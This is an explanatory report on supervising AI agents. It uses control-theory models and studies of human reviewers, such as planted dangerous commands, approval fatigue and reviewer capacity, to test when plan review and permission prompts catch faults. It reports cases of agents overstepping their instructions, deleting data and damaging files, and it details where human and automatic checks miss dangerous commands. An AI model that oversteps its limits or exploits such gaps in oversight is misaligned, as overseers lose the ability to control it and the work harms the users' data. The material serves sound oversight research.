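A fast-changing plan can also destabilise an agent that copes well with each version of the plan. Kokotovic describes a standard warning from control theory that a system that is stable under every fixed setting can become unstable when the settings change quickly. The system stays stable if *ε* is small enough and the settings change at a limited speed. Testing an agent under one fixed plan after another is therefore not enough if it revises its plan while still recovering from errors.

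The engineer can use the logs to count how many plan changes the agent made during a sub-task and how many it made between sub-tasks, when someone could have reviewed them. If it made most of them during sub-tasks, the engineer can have the agent stop for review before it changes the plan, or the company can treat plan changes as fast decisions and stop relying on plan review to catch them.

### Jumps with no way back

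A system is stable if it returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. If the agent deletes the only copy of the data, it cannot restore that data, however quickly it normally recovers. Arguments based on averages don't cover such an action either. If each action had a one-in-10,000 chance of permanently destroying data, the chance of this happening at least once in 2,400 actions would be 21%, even if the agent repaired every other fault within seconds.

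No separation ratio accounts for this, and a clean log is weak evidence because the event may not have happened yet. The agent's permissions are better evidence. If they allow such an action under the approved plan, the action needs its own safeguard, whatever the results for the other 2,399.

### Weakly connected sub-tasks

Layers often separate because the parts of a system affect one another only weakly. Ando and Simon studied such systems, which they called nearly decomposable, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). A table with a row and a column for every variable can show how strongly each variable affects every other. In a nearly decomposable system, the variables fall into groups, with large entries within each group and entries close to zero between groups.

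Such a system behaves like two simpler ones combined. In the short run, each group settles as if the other groups weren't there. In the long run, the groups influence one another, but by then a single number can describe each group.

Suppose an agent runs four copying programs, two on each of two servers, and redistributes the waiting work at every step. Each step halves the difference in backlog between programs on the same server, but reduces the difference between the servers by only 1%. After ten steps, the difference within a server is down to 0.1% of its original size, while 90% of the difference between servers remains. At that point, one backlog figure for each server is enough to predict what happens next. The difference between the servers takes about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its original size.

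The approximation is better when the links between groups are weaker. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, derived its accuracy for random systems from the strongest coupling between groups and from properties of the groups themselves, including how tightly each is connected internally. Kokotovic connects this older work with the singular perturbation model by showing that weak links between groups produce the fast and slow timescales. Engineers can also use the slow behaviour to identify the groups. One such method divided a network of 42 generating machines in the western United States into ten areas.

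For an agent, the table would have a row and a column for each of the 40 sub-tasks. Each entry would count how often an action in one sub-task changed data that another sub-task used. If only 24 of the 2,400 actions did so, the sub-tasks would be nearly independent by that count, and an engineer could reasonably review one summary per sub-task. But the count treats all 24 actions as equally important, and one of them might be the deletion of the old database, which affects all 40 sub-tasks. Each action therefore needs to be weighted by the harm it could cause in other sub-tasks.

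The choice of summary also matters. A total makes a good slow variable when the fast changes don't affect it. In Banasiak's example, prey move quickly between two places, which changes the number in each place but not the total. In the migration, the number of copied records and the number still waiting both change every 12 seconds, but their sum should stay the same unless customers join or leave. An engineer who watched only one of the two numbers could miss an unexplained fall in the sum.

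### Safety limits on slow quantities

A company may care less that the agent follows the plan exactly than that it stays within some limit, such as never filling more than 90% of the disk. *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) proves when a limit that holds in the reduced model also holds in the full system. The fast part must settle quickly at every slow state, *ε* must be small enough, and the controller must keep the reduced model inside the limit with some margin.

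The margin allows for whatever the fast part does before it settles. In the proof, the largest permitted *ε* falls to zero as the margin does, roughly in proportion when the margin is small. The system must also start far enough inside the limit to allow for any initial disturbance in the fast part.

Suppose the migration plan never takes the disk above 88%, but each batch creates temporary files that briefly fill another 5%. Although the plan meets the 90% limit, the job exceeds it when it runs, filling as much as 93% of the disk. A reviewer who knew about the temporary files would cap the plan at 85%.

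Di Gregorio and colleagues tested the result on a simulated robot arm with two joints. They designed the safety controller for the arm's movement, ignoring the electrical behaviour of the motors, and tried ten values of *ε* between 0.001 and 0.035. The arm stayed within its limits at the lower values and exceeded them above a threshold.

Their second simulation more closely resembles an agent with an automatic check, because the fast part was the software that worked out a safe action. The system had to keep a number between 0 and 10 while its preferred action pushed it down. A check that computed the exact answer at every step always kept the number in range, but one that improved its answer gradually did so only when it ran fast enough. A slow check therefore needs testing as part of the system, even if its answers are eventually right.

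These limits can refer only to slow quantities like disk use. A rule such as "never delete the only copy" concerns a single fast action, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Agents that move in steps

An obvious objection is that agents act one command at a time, while differential equations describe smooth change.

The difference matters even in the worked example. Suppose each action is meant to close the remaining gap in the correction but changes the correction by 2.1 times the gap. The gap then reverses direction and grows by 10% with every action, although the smooth version of the same equation would be stable.

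Carnevale, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory*, provide a theory for systems that move in steps. Their slow state changes by *δ S(x, z)* at each step, where *S* is the slow update and *δ* scales it down. The fast state moves to *F(x, z)*. If the reduced model also closes in on its target at a steady rate, the whole system does so whenever *δ* is below 1 and below

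*c_S (1 − c_F) / (L_FIX L_S (c_S + L_R))*

In this formula, *c_F* is the fraction of the fast part's error that remains after each step, and *c_S* is the fraction of the slow error that the reduced model removes. The *L* constants measure sensitivity. *L_FIX* is how far the fast part's resting value moves when the slow state changes, *L_S* is how strongly errors in the fast part affect the slow update, and *L_R* is how strongly the reduced update responds to the slow state.

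In one stepwise version of the worked example, each action removes half of the gap between *z* and *−x*, and the slow update is *S* = 0.5*z*. *L_FIX* is 1 and the other four constants are all 0.5, so the bound is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Solving the equations directly shows that this system remains stable for every *δ* up to 2. The bound is conservative, so exceeding it doesn't prove that a system will fail.

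In a simulation by Carnevale and colleagues, a controller adjusted a process that was still responding to earlier adjustments. The controller found the best setting when *δ* was just under the bound. It became unstable when *δ* was 1, even though the reduced model converged under the same settings.

The theory also extends to random systems, which makes it more relevant to language models. But the extension requires that no random draw can move the fast part away from its resting value once it gets there. An agent that occasionally mistypes a file name, even when everything is going well, doesn't meet that requirement.

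A harder problem is that all these constants depend on a measure of distance. *L_FIX* is finite only if a small change in the plan leads to a limited change in the agent's settled behaviour. But changing one word, from "archive the old database" to "delete the old database", reverses the outcome. A useful measure of distance between plans would have to treat this change as large and a harmless rewording as small. It's hard to see how anyone could define one without first working out the consequences of each plan, which is the work the reviewer hoped to simplify.

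Near-decomposability avoids part of the problem because it also applies to Markov chains, which move at random between separate states with fixed probabilities and don't require a distance between states. But fixed probabilities are a strong assumption for a language-model agent, whose next action can depend on anything in its earlier text. A complete state would have to include the whole conversation, the files and the databases. An analyst would have to lump many such states together, and a lumped state such as "copying billing addresses" might then cover both a healthy run and one with 300 blank addresses.

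### What is theorem and what is analogy

The theorems apply to equations that meet their stated conditions. The rates of 1.01 and 101 follow from the worked equations and are correct to the precision given. Carnevale and colleagues proved their formula for the systems they define. They applied their theory to control algorithms, and Di Gregorio and colleagues applied theirs to a simulated arm and a simple control problem. Neither group studied language-model agents.

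These results apply to agents only by analogy, which includes treating *x* as distance from the plan, *z* as a correction and *ε* as a recovery time. Nobody has derived the worked equations from the behaviour of a real agent. A company that measured a separation ratio of 0.01 could not conclude that plan review misses only 1% of problems.

The analogy is still useful for finding reasons to distrust plan review. If the logs show repairs that cause more faults than they fix, or plans that change in the middle of a sub-task, an engineer can conclude without a theorem that reviewing the plan alone is inadequate. Good results are weaker evidence, because they cover only the plans, faults and run lengths that someone has tried. They would justify letting the agent do routine copying without a person approving each batch, as long as the records remain recoverable, but not letting it delete the old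 database.

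## Measure how long people take to review and how much they catch

Reviewing a decision helps only if the reviewer finishes in time and spots what is wrong with it. Timing a review is easy, but finding out what reviewers miss is harder because someone has to know which decisions were faulty.

### The time test

A person can affect a decision only if they notice it, understand it and act before its effects become permanent. Review time covers all three steps. When the person checks after the agent has acted, the test is:

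*time to visibility + review time < reversal window*

In the migration, the engineer has at least 18 minutes to deal with missing records once they show up. Suppose the engineer takes five minutes to notice the alert, three to find the cause and one to restart the copy. The review passes because it takes nine minutes in total, which is within the 18-minute limit.

The time limit is different when a person reviews a decision before the agent acts. The person has from when the decision first appears in the plan until the agent carries it out. An approval prompt removes this limit if the agent waits indefinitely for an answer, but waiting delays the job.

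Average review times can be misleading. If reviews average ten minutes but one in ten takes 25, one in ten misses the 18-minute limit. The test should use the slow reviews, including those that start late because the engineer was at lunch.

### Takeover times in driving

A partly automated car alerts its driver to take over when it can't handle the road ahead. In a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76, 90% of drivers looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds of the alert after a highly distracting drive. They had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and switched off the automation within 7 to 8. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and speedometer, which is a better sign that they knew what was happening around them, so they drove for several seconds before they had taken in the traffic.

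Approval prompts can leave the same gap. The time to a click measures how quickly the engineer can respond, but they may need much longer to understand the command.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, they had already taken over in the same experiment, or the alert used sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. The average takeover time and the spread rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to make some drivers very slow. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, linked alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter. For an agent, this is a reason to send the engineer an audible alert about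 a plan decision instead of adding a line to the log.

An engineer supervising an agent has less information than a driver, who can look out of the window, so remote driving is a closer comparison. Mutzenich (2022), in a thesis on remote operators, expects them to be less aware of the vehicle's situation than someone sitting in it. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite a study by Scholtz, Antonishek and Young in which the average intervention in remote driving took 161 seconds. That figure seems to cover the whole intervention, not just the first reaction, so it isn't directly comparable with the takeover times. Nickerson and Skiena caution against generalising from one study, but they doubt that an operator could give one vehicle that much attention while monitoring the others.

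### The 30-minute allowance in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators allow much more time. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that a plant's safety systems should cope with a fast fault for about 30 minutes before anyone has to help. After that, operators need enough time to detect the fault, diagnose it, plan a response and complete it. The guide quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suggests that a cautious safety analysis might assume no operator action in the control room for the first 30 minutes, or elsewhere on the site for the first 60, and still have to show that the plant is safe.

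These figures are design allowances, not measured reaction times. The plant's owner still has to model a fault to find out how much time it leaves, and analyse the task, simulate it or watch people do it to find out how much time operators need. Owners of simpler facilities can argue for a shorter allowance. If a reactor design relies on operators acting in less than 30 minutes, European regulators expect a justification and written procedures that staff regularly practise in a full simulator. In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) covers how to calculate, validate and track such times.

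Regulators also disagree about when to start counting. ONR counts from when the operator becomes aware of the need to act, while the European regulators' association counts from the event that created that need. In the migration, up to 12 minutes can pass between the two, so the time test lists the time to visibility separately.

Much of the difference between seven seconds and 30 minutes comes from how much there is to diagnose. A driver who sees a stopped lorry knows roughly what to do, while a reactor alarm may have many causes. Similarly, a reviewer has less to diagnose in a copying command than in a plan decision.

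### Why watching makes people slower

Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding what matters in the current situation. People who do a job themselves maintain it without much effort because they remember why they took the last step, while people who only watch have to rebuild it from what is on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues connect AI agents with this "out-of-the-loop" problem from earlier research on automation. They add that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to slow analysis in the middle of a task, as they must when they suddenly receive a request for approval.

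*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested how well people notice manipulative website designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data, when they supervise a web-browsing agent. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of an agent doing eight others. One panel on the screen showed the agent's written plan and another showed its actions. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the panels and often missed actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some looked only at the product the agent had picked. Participants said they had not noticed a manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone.

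Supervision still improved the results. Participants avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They often did so by stopping the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, without working out what was wrong with the page. An engineer can also prevent harm without diagnosing the problem, if stopping the agent causes little disruption. Halting an online purchase causes very little, but halting a migration at every surprise could lose the company a day's work.

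After half an hour away, the engineer also returns to 150 new actions, any of which might explain the one now on the screen.

### Anthropic's planted-command study

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of how well people judge approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran even if they did.

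The testers caught the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a separate model judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they blocked.

Therefore, 110 commands got past both the testers and the automatic check, and adding a person to the check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses, which the testers rarely did here.

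The testers also got worse as the sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Habit and fatigue are the obvious explanation, though part of the drop might come from differences between testers, since those who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Either way, testers paid little attention to the late prompts.

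A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because someone who refused every prompt would catch every dangerous command but get no work done. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind, they were four to five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one. That would mean they were reading some prompts, though not many.

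The 13.6% rate may not apply to all reviewers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Paid testers may also care more about finishing than an engineer responsible for a customer database would. Anthropic was announcing that auto mode would become the default, and a poor result for human reviewers supported that decision. The result is still useful because the right answer to each planted prompt was known, the sample was large, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a modest bias to explain.

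Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and warns that the check can't simply replace careful human review of such changes.

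### What rejection rates show

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests and 39% of plans. This difference doesn't prove that they review plans far more carefully, because a rejection rate also depends on how many requests deserve rejection. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.5% of commands, and a reviewer who rejected 3% would be rejecting safe ones too.

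Plans also give people more to disagree with. A user may reject one without having found an error, perhaps because they prefer a different library or have just thought of another requirement.

Approvals are just as hard to interpret. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people can keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, rather than because their trust has grown. Many commands also run without anyone being asked to approve them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

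The way tools present decisions probably explains part of the gap. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most informative displays, such as plans and line-by-line comparisons of changed files, appear with the rarest approvals, while frequent prompts usually show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents in which agents damaged files. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

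*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) gives reason to doubt that rejections measure how well reviewers detect flaws. In this experiment, 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three were flawed. About half the participants couldn't edit the plans and only said whether they trusted them. Averaging the published results for this group gives a distrust rate of about 13% for both flawed and sound plans, so their distrust was no evidence that a plan was flawed.

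The participants who could edit plans didn't do much better. They slightly improved one flawed plan but made each of the three sound plans worse on average. In another task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick the wrong travel itinerary while carrying it out, an error that reviewing the plan could not have prevented. Only 3% to 6% of those runs succeeded when the agent carried out the plan alone, compared with 22% to 23% when people could step in.

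These were online participants doing set tasks, and some flaws were subtle, such as a single step that combined two transactions. Developers may judge plans for their own software much better, but we can't tell from a 39% rejection rate whether they do.

### Independent studies of prompts and code review

People caught far more in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse all 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds per prompt.

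Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher rate. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, sessions ended long before 50 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. People probably look harder for something that turns up every few prompts than for something that turns up once. The result also isn't purely a measure of attention. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. But 12 also approved the unrequested, permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

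Reviewing finished code takes longer, and people still miss a lot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests didn't reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

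Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes of reading would have revealed the defects they missed. Still, they suggest that a quick, confident review deserves little trust.

Attention faded quickly here too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task whose tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. This feedback may have helped for longer than a failed test did, though practice could also account for some of the improvement.

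People who are careful in one kind of review aren't always careful in another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 67% of the others, which isn't a reliable difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were more careful with destructive commands and sensitive data. These findings are self-reported, but they make it hard to attribute Anthropic's result to careless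 paid testers alone.

The studies make it fairly clear that people miss many faults, especially when prompts are frequent, terse and nearly always harmless. They don't give a catch rate that a company could apply to its own engineers, so the company has to measure one using the faults it worries about and the screens its engineers see.

### The time test in the migration

Suppose the engineer needs 20 seconds to review an action, five minutes for a sub-task choice and 30 minutes for a plan decision. The middle column of this table is the reversal window minus the time to visibility, both from the inventory.

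| Decision | Time left once the effects are visible | Review time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one batch, with records missing | At least 18 minutes | 20 seconds | Passes |
| Copy one batch, with blank addresses | None | 20 seconds | Fails |
| Do the billing addresses next | At least 18 minutes | 5 minutes | Passes |
| Copy in batches instead of all at once | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Fails, with no time to spare |
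| Delete the old database | None | 20 seconds | Fails |

The engineer can review a single copying action in time to catch missing records, but can't keep up with every action. A new one arrives every 12 seconds and each takes 20 seconds to review, so the engineer falls eight seconds further behind with each one. Blank addresses don't come to light until two weeks later, so reading faster wouldn't help the engineer catch them in time.

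The sub-task choice passes comfortably, though the review may take longer than five minutes. Five minutes is close to the average time Dissanayake and colleagues recorded when people missed a defect. When people fixed one, the average was 10.8 minutes, which would still fit into the 18 minutes available. The agent would take another 54 actions in the meantime, and the engineer might have to undo some of them.

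The plan decision fails even though it stays in force for hours. The comparison that reveals the missed customer edits runs every half hour, which uses up half of the one-hour window, and the review takes the other half. The company could run the comparison every ten minutes, which would leave 20 minutes to spare. Better still, the engineer could review the choice as soon as it appears in the plan, before the agent has copied anything.

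The deletion has no reversal window, so the engineer has to review it beforehand. Twelve seconds' notice is too short even for a 20-second review, and this review would take longer. Twenty seconds may be enough to read a delete command, but the engineer also has to know whether seven hours of copying worked, which makes the review more like that of a plan decision. If the agent waits for an answer, the engineer can take the full 30 minutes. But if the company also required approval for every other action, this prompt would come after about 2,250 others, and people in Anthropic's study were missing about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

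## Work out how much one supervisor can review

The time test treats each decision as if the engineer had nothing else to do. A five-minute review fits into an 18-minute window, but not if three other five-minute reviews come first. The load test checks for this by adding up everything one person has to review during a job:

*utilisation = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) / T*

Here *n₁* is the number of decisions of one kind, *r₁* is the time it takes to review one of them, and *T* is the supervisor's total time. Utilisation is the share of that time required by tasks that need attention. If it is above 100%, some reviews won't happen. Research on people who supervise several robots or aircraft suggests that the practical limit is well below 100%.

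### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. It depends on two times, which *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) defines for robots. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot, on average, before its expected performance falls below a chosen level. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and instruct it.

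Suppose each machine runs for 30 minutes without help and then needs five minutes of attention. While one machine runs, the supervisor can attend to 30/5 = 6 others in turn, getting back to the first just as it needs help again. That makes seven machines in all:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Seven machines need 35 minutes of attention in every 35-minute cycle, so the supervisor never has a free moment. This schedule also works only if the machines need help in perfect rotation, because if two need it at once, one has to wait.

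Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each machine waits five minutes for attention, fan-out falls from seven to 30/(5 + 5) + 1 = 4. A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many machines a person could control.

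Waiting time itself depends on the number of machines, which complicates the correction. Queueing theory shows how quickly it grows as machines are added. The table below keeps the averages of 30 and five minutes but draws the individual times at random from exponential distributions. The last column gives the corrected formula's result for each average wait.

| Machines | Supervisor's utilisation | Average wait for attention | Fan-out with that wait |
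|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 2.7 minutes | 4.9 |
| 5 | 64% | 4.1 minutes | 4.3 |
| 7 | 81% | 8 minutes | 3.3 |
| 10 | 96% | 17 minutes | 2.3 |

The fan-out is at least as large as the number of machines only when there are four machines. These waits are also based on the assumption that the supervisor notices every request immediately. A company that measured waiting times with two agents and used them to plan for ten would badly overestimate what one person could handle.

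### The experiment with four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulation where 12 people each supervised four unmanned military aircraft. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated unmanned aircraft. The aircraft started with planned routes and targets, which the participants had to change when something unexpected happened. They also answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

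The participants were divided among four displays, with three people using each:

- a table of text listing targets and times
- a colour-coded timeline with the same information
- the timeline, plus warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline, with aircraft that armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

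The researchers then calculated fan-out from the times they had recorded in the busier session. Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% fall was for the group with automatic firing, whose members had to step in only for exceptions but still overlooked aircraft that needed them.

Lost awareness accounted for 63% of waiting in the easier session and 72% in the busier one. The researchers counted waiting as lost awareness whenever an aircraft needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, such as when an operator forgot to fire and left the aircraft circling. Some of those operators may have been thinking about the problem, so the true share could be lower.

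The display with warnings and suggestions unexpectedly led its users to keep trying to perfect the schedule. They failed to notice aircraft in trouble and then faced several difficult problems at once. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that this group wasn't effectively controlling its four aircraft. A screen that keeps suggesting improvements to an agent's plan could distract an engineer in the same way.

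The experiment is stronger evidence that waiting matters than for any particular percentage. Everyone supervised exactly four aircraft, so the drops are in calculated capacity, and nobody tested whether people could control the calculated number of aircraft. Each display also had only three people, so one unusually slow person could change a group's result considerably.

### The 70% threshold

Cummings and Mitchell cite three earlier studies, one co-written by Cummings, as showing that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Queues may be one reason, since the average wait in the table above doubles as utilisation rises from 64% to 81%. A supervisor who is nearly always busy also has little time to look for problems that haven't triggered an alert.

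The 70% threshold comes from research on people operating machines, not engineers reviewing AI agents. Utilisation also measures only time, so an hour of routine approvals counts the same as an hour of difficult diagnosis. The threshold is therefore a reasonable planning limit, but staying below it doesn't guarantee good reviews. In Anthropic's planted-command study, people missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

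Very low utilisation has its own risk, because bored supervisors lose awareness too.

### Different machines and shared problems

Fan-out assumes that the machines are similar and that their tasks are independent. The first assumption is easy to relax, because each machine's share of the supervisor's time can be calculated separately and then added up. A machine's share is its interaction time divided by the sum of its neglect and interaction times. A machine that needs five minutes of help after every 30 minutes of working alone takes up 14% of the supervisor's time, while one that needs ten minutes of help after every ten takes up 50%.

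Dependence between machines is harder to handle. Crandall and Cummings note that interactions between robots can greatly affect a team, but leave them out by assuming independent tasks. Suppose four agents use the same customer database and one of them renames a column. All four may stop and ask for help within seconds. If each request takes five minutes, the last agent waits 15 minutes, however long the agents normally run without trouble. Restoring the old name to fix the first agent's problem could also break something the second has just built.

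*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can cause failures and that oversight can become overloaded before people can intervene. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. To look for this, a company can check its logs for clusters of requests for help, then test its staffing against the largest cluster instead of the average load.

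Neglect time is based on average performance, so a supervisor can't use it, or the separation ratio, to judge whether an irreversible action is safe to leave unattended. Fan-out is useful only for planning attention to recoverable problems.

### How Anthropic's staff supervise agents

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It reports that by August the agents in employees' interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

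For these ratios, the study counted the time agents spent generating text and using tools, including time spent by subagents, which are helpers that another agent starts. It estimated human hours by assuming a 40-hour week. One employee could account for many agent hours by supervising a single session that starts several subagents, so the ratios don't mean that each employee supervises six or 19 agents.

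*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in sessions was spent waiting for a person. This is the same kind of delay that lowers fan-out, but it isn't necessarily a safety problem, because an agent does no damage while it waits for an answer. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The danger comes if a company tries to recover the lost time by letting agents continue without an answer.

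The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

| Department | Reading time per person per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours |

A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent 70% of a 40-hour week reading would get through less than 7% of the agents' output. Much of that output is probably routine, and nobody needs to read all of it to supervise well. But judging whether code is correct could take longer than reading it at 250 words a minute, so these figures could understate the time needed for a full review.

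Deciding what to read first is also difficult. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. If three routine five-minute requests come before a serious one, the serious one waits an extra 15 minutes. Hochstein links this to the view in older automation research that a machine needs some model of what people are doing before it can judge when to interrupt them.

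Employees have responded by spending more of their sessions on managing agents, such as writing instructions for them, planning their work or building dashboards to monitor them. The share of interactive sessions used for this rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. An automatic classifier estimated these shares from 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they don't measure working time. Some staff have an agent sort the requests from other agents. That could shorten the queue, but the engineer would then need to know how often the sorting agent puts a serious request at the bottom.

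Anthropic sells these agents, and outsiders can't reproduce its results because it published only aggregate figures. Its staff also probably use agents more heavily than people at most companies. The study is still a useful example of what happens when agents produce far more than their supervisors can read.

### The ParallelPilot experiment

Better tools can reduce the time agents spend waiting. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for developers who run several coding agents at once. It helps them divide the work so that agents don't edit the same files, keeps a log for each agent, and shows on one dashboard which agents have finished or need an answer. Before building it, the researchers interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom worked with two to four agents at a time. The developers said they sometimes didn't notice that an agent had stalled or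 was waiting for them.

In September 2026, the researchers reported an experiment in which 16 developers each worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without it. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
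| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Tasks completed per minute rose by 63%. The last two differences, which came from participants' own ratings, were small enough to be chance, but a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a study of 16 people. One participant who preferred working without the tool worried about giving up control and admitted to "not thinking as hard" with it.

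More importantly for oversight, participants didn't have to merge the code or do the slow work of deciding whether it was right, though the researchers did check that each completed task matched a real change. In terms of fan-out, the tool seems to have reduced waiting, especially waiting caused by lost awareness, but the experiment gives no evidence that developers could review code any faster. Someone who completes 36% more tasks also has roughly 36% more code to review.

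Some of the improvement may have come from training. Participants watched a five-minute video about planning and monitoring parallel work before using the tool, but had no such training for working without it. Six of the eight people who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it. A company could teach those habits without buying new software.

### The migration's review budget

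The load test for the migration uses the review times from the time test:

| Decision | Number | Review time | Total | Share of eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 2,400 | 20 seconds | 800 minutes | 167% |
| Sub-task choice | 40 | 5 minutes | 200 minutes | 42% |
| Plan decision | 4 | 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 25% |

Reviewing every action in an eight-hour job would take 13.3 hours, so the engineer can't do it even with no other work. Reviewing all the sub-task choices and plan decisions would take 320 of the 480 minutes (67%), only 16 minutes below the 70% limit of 336 minutes.

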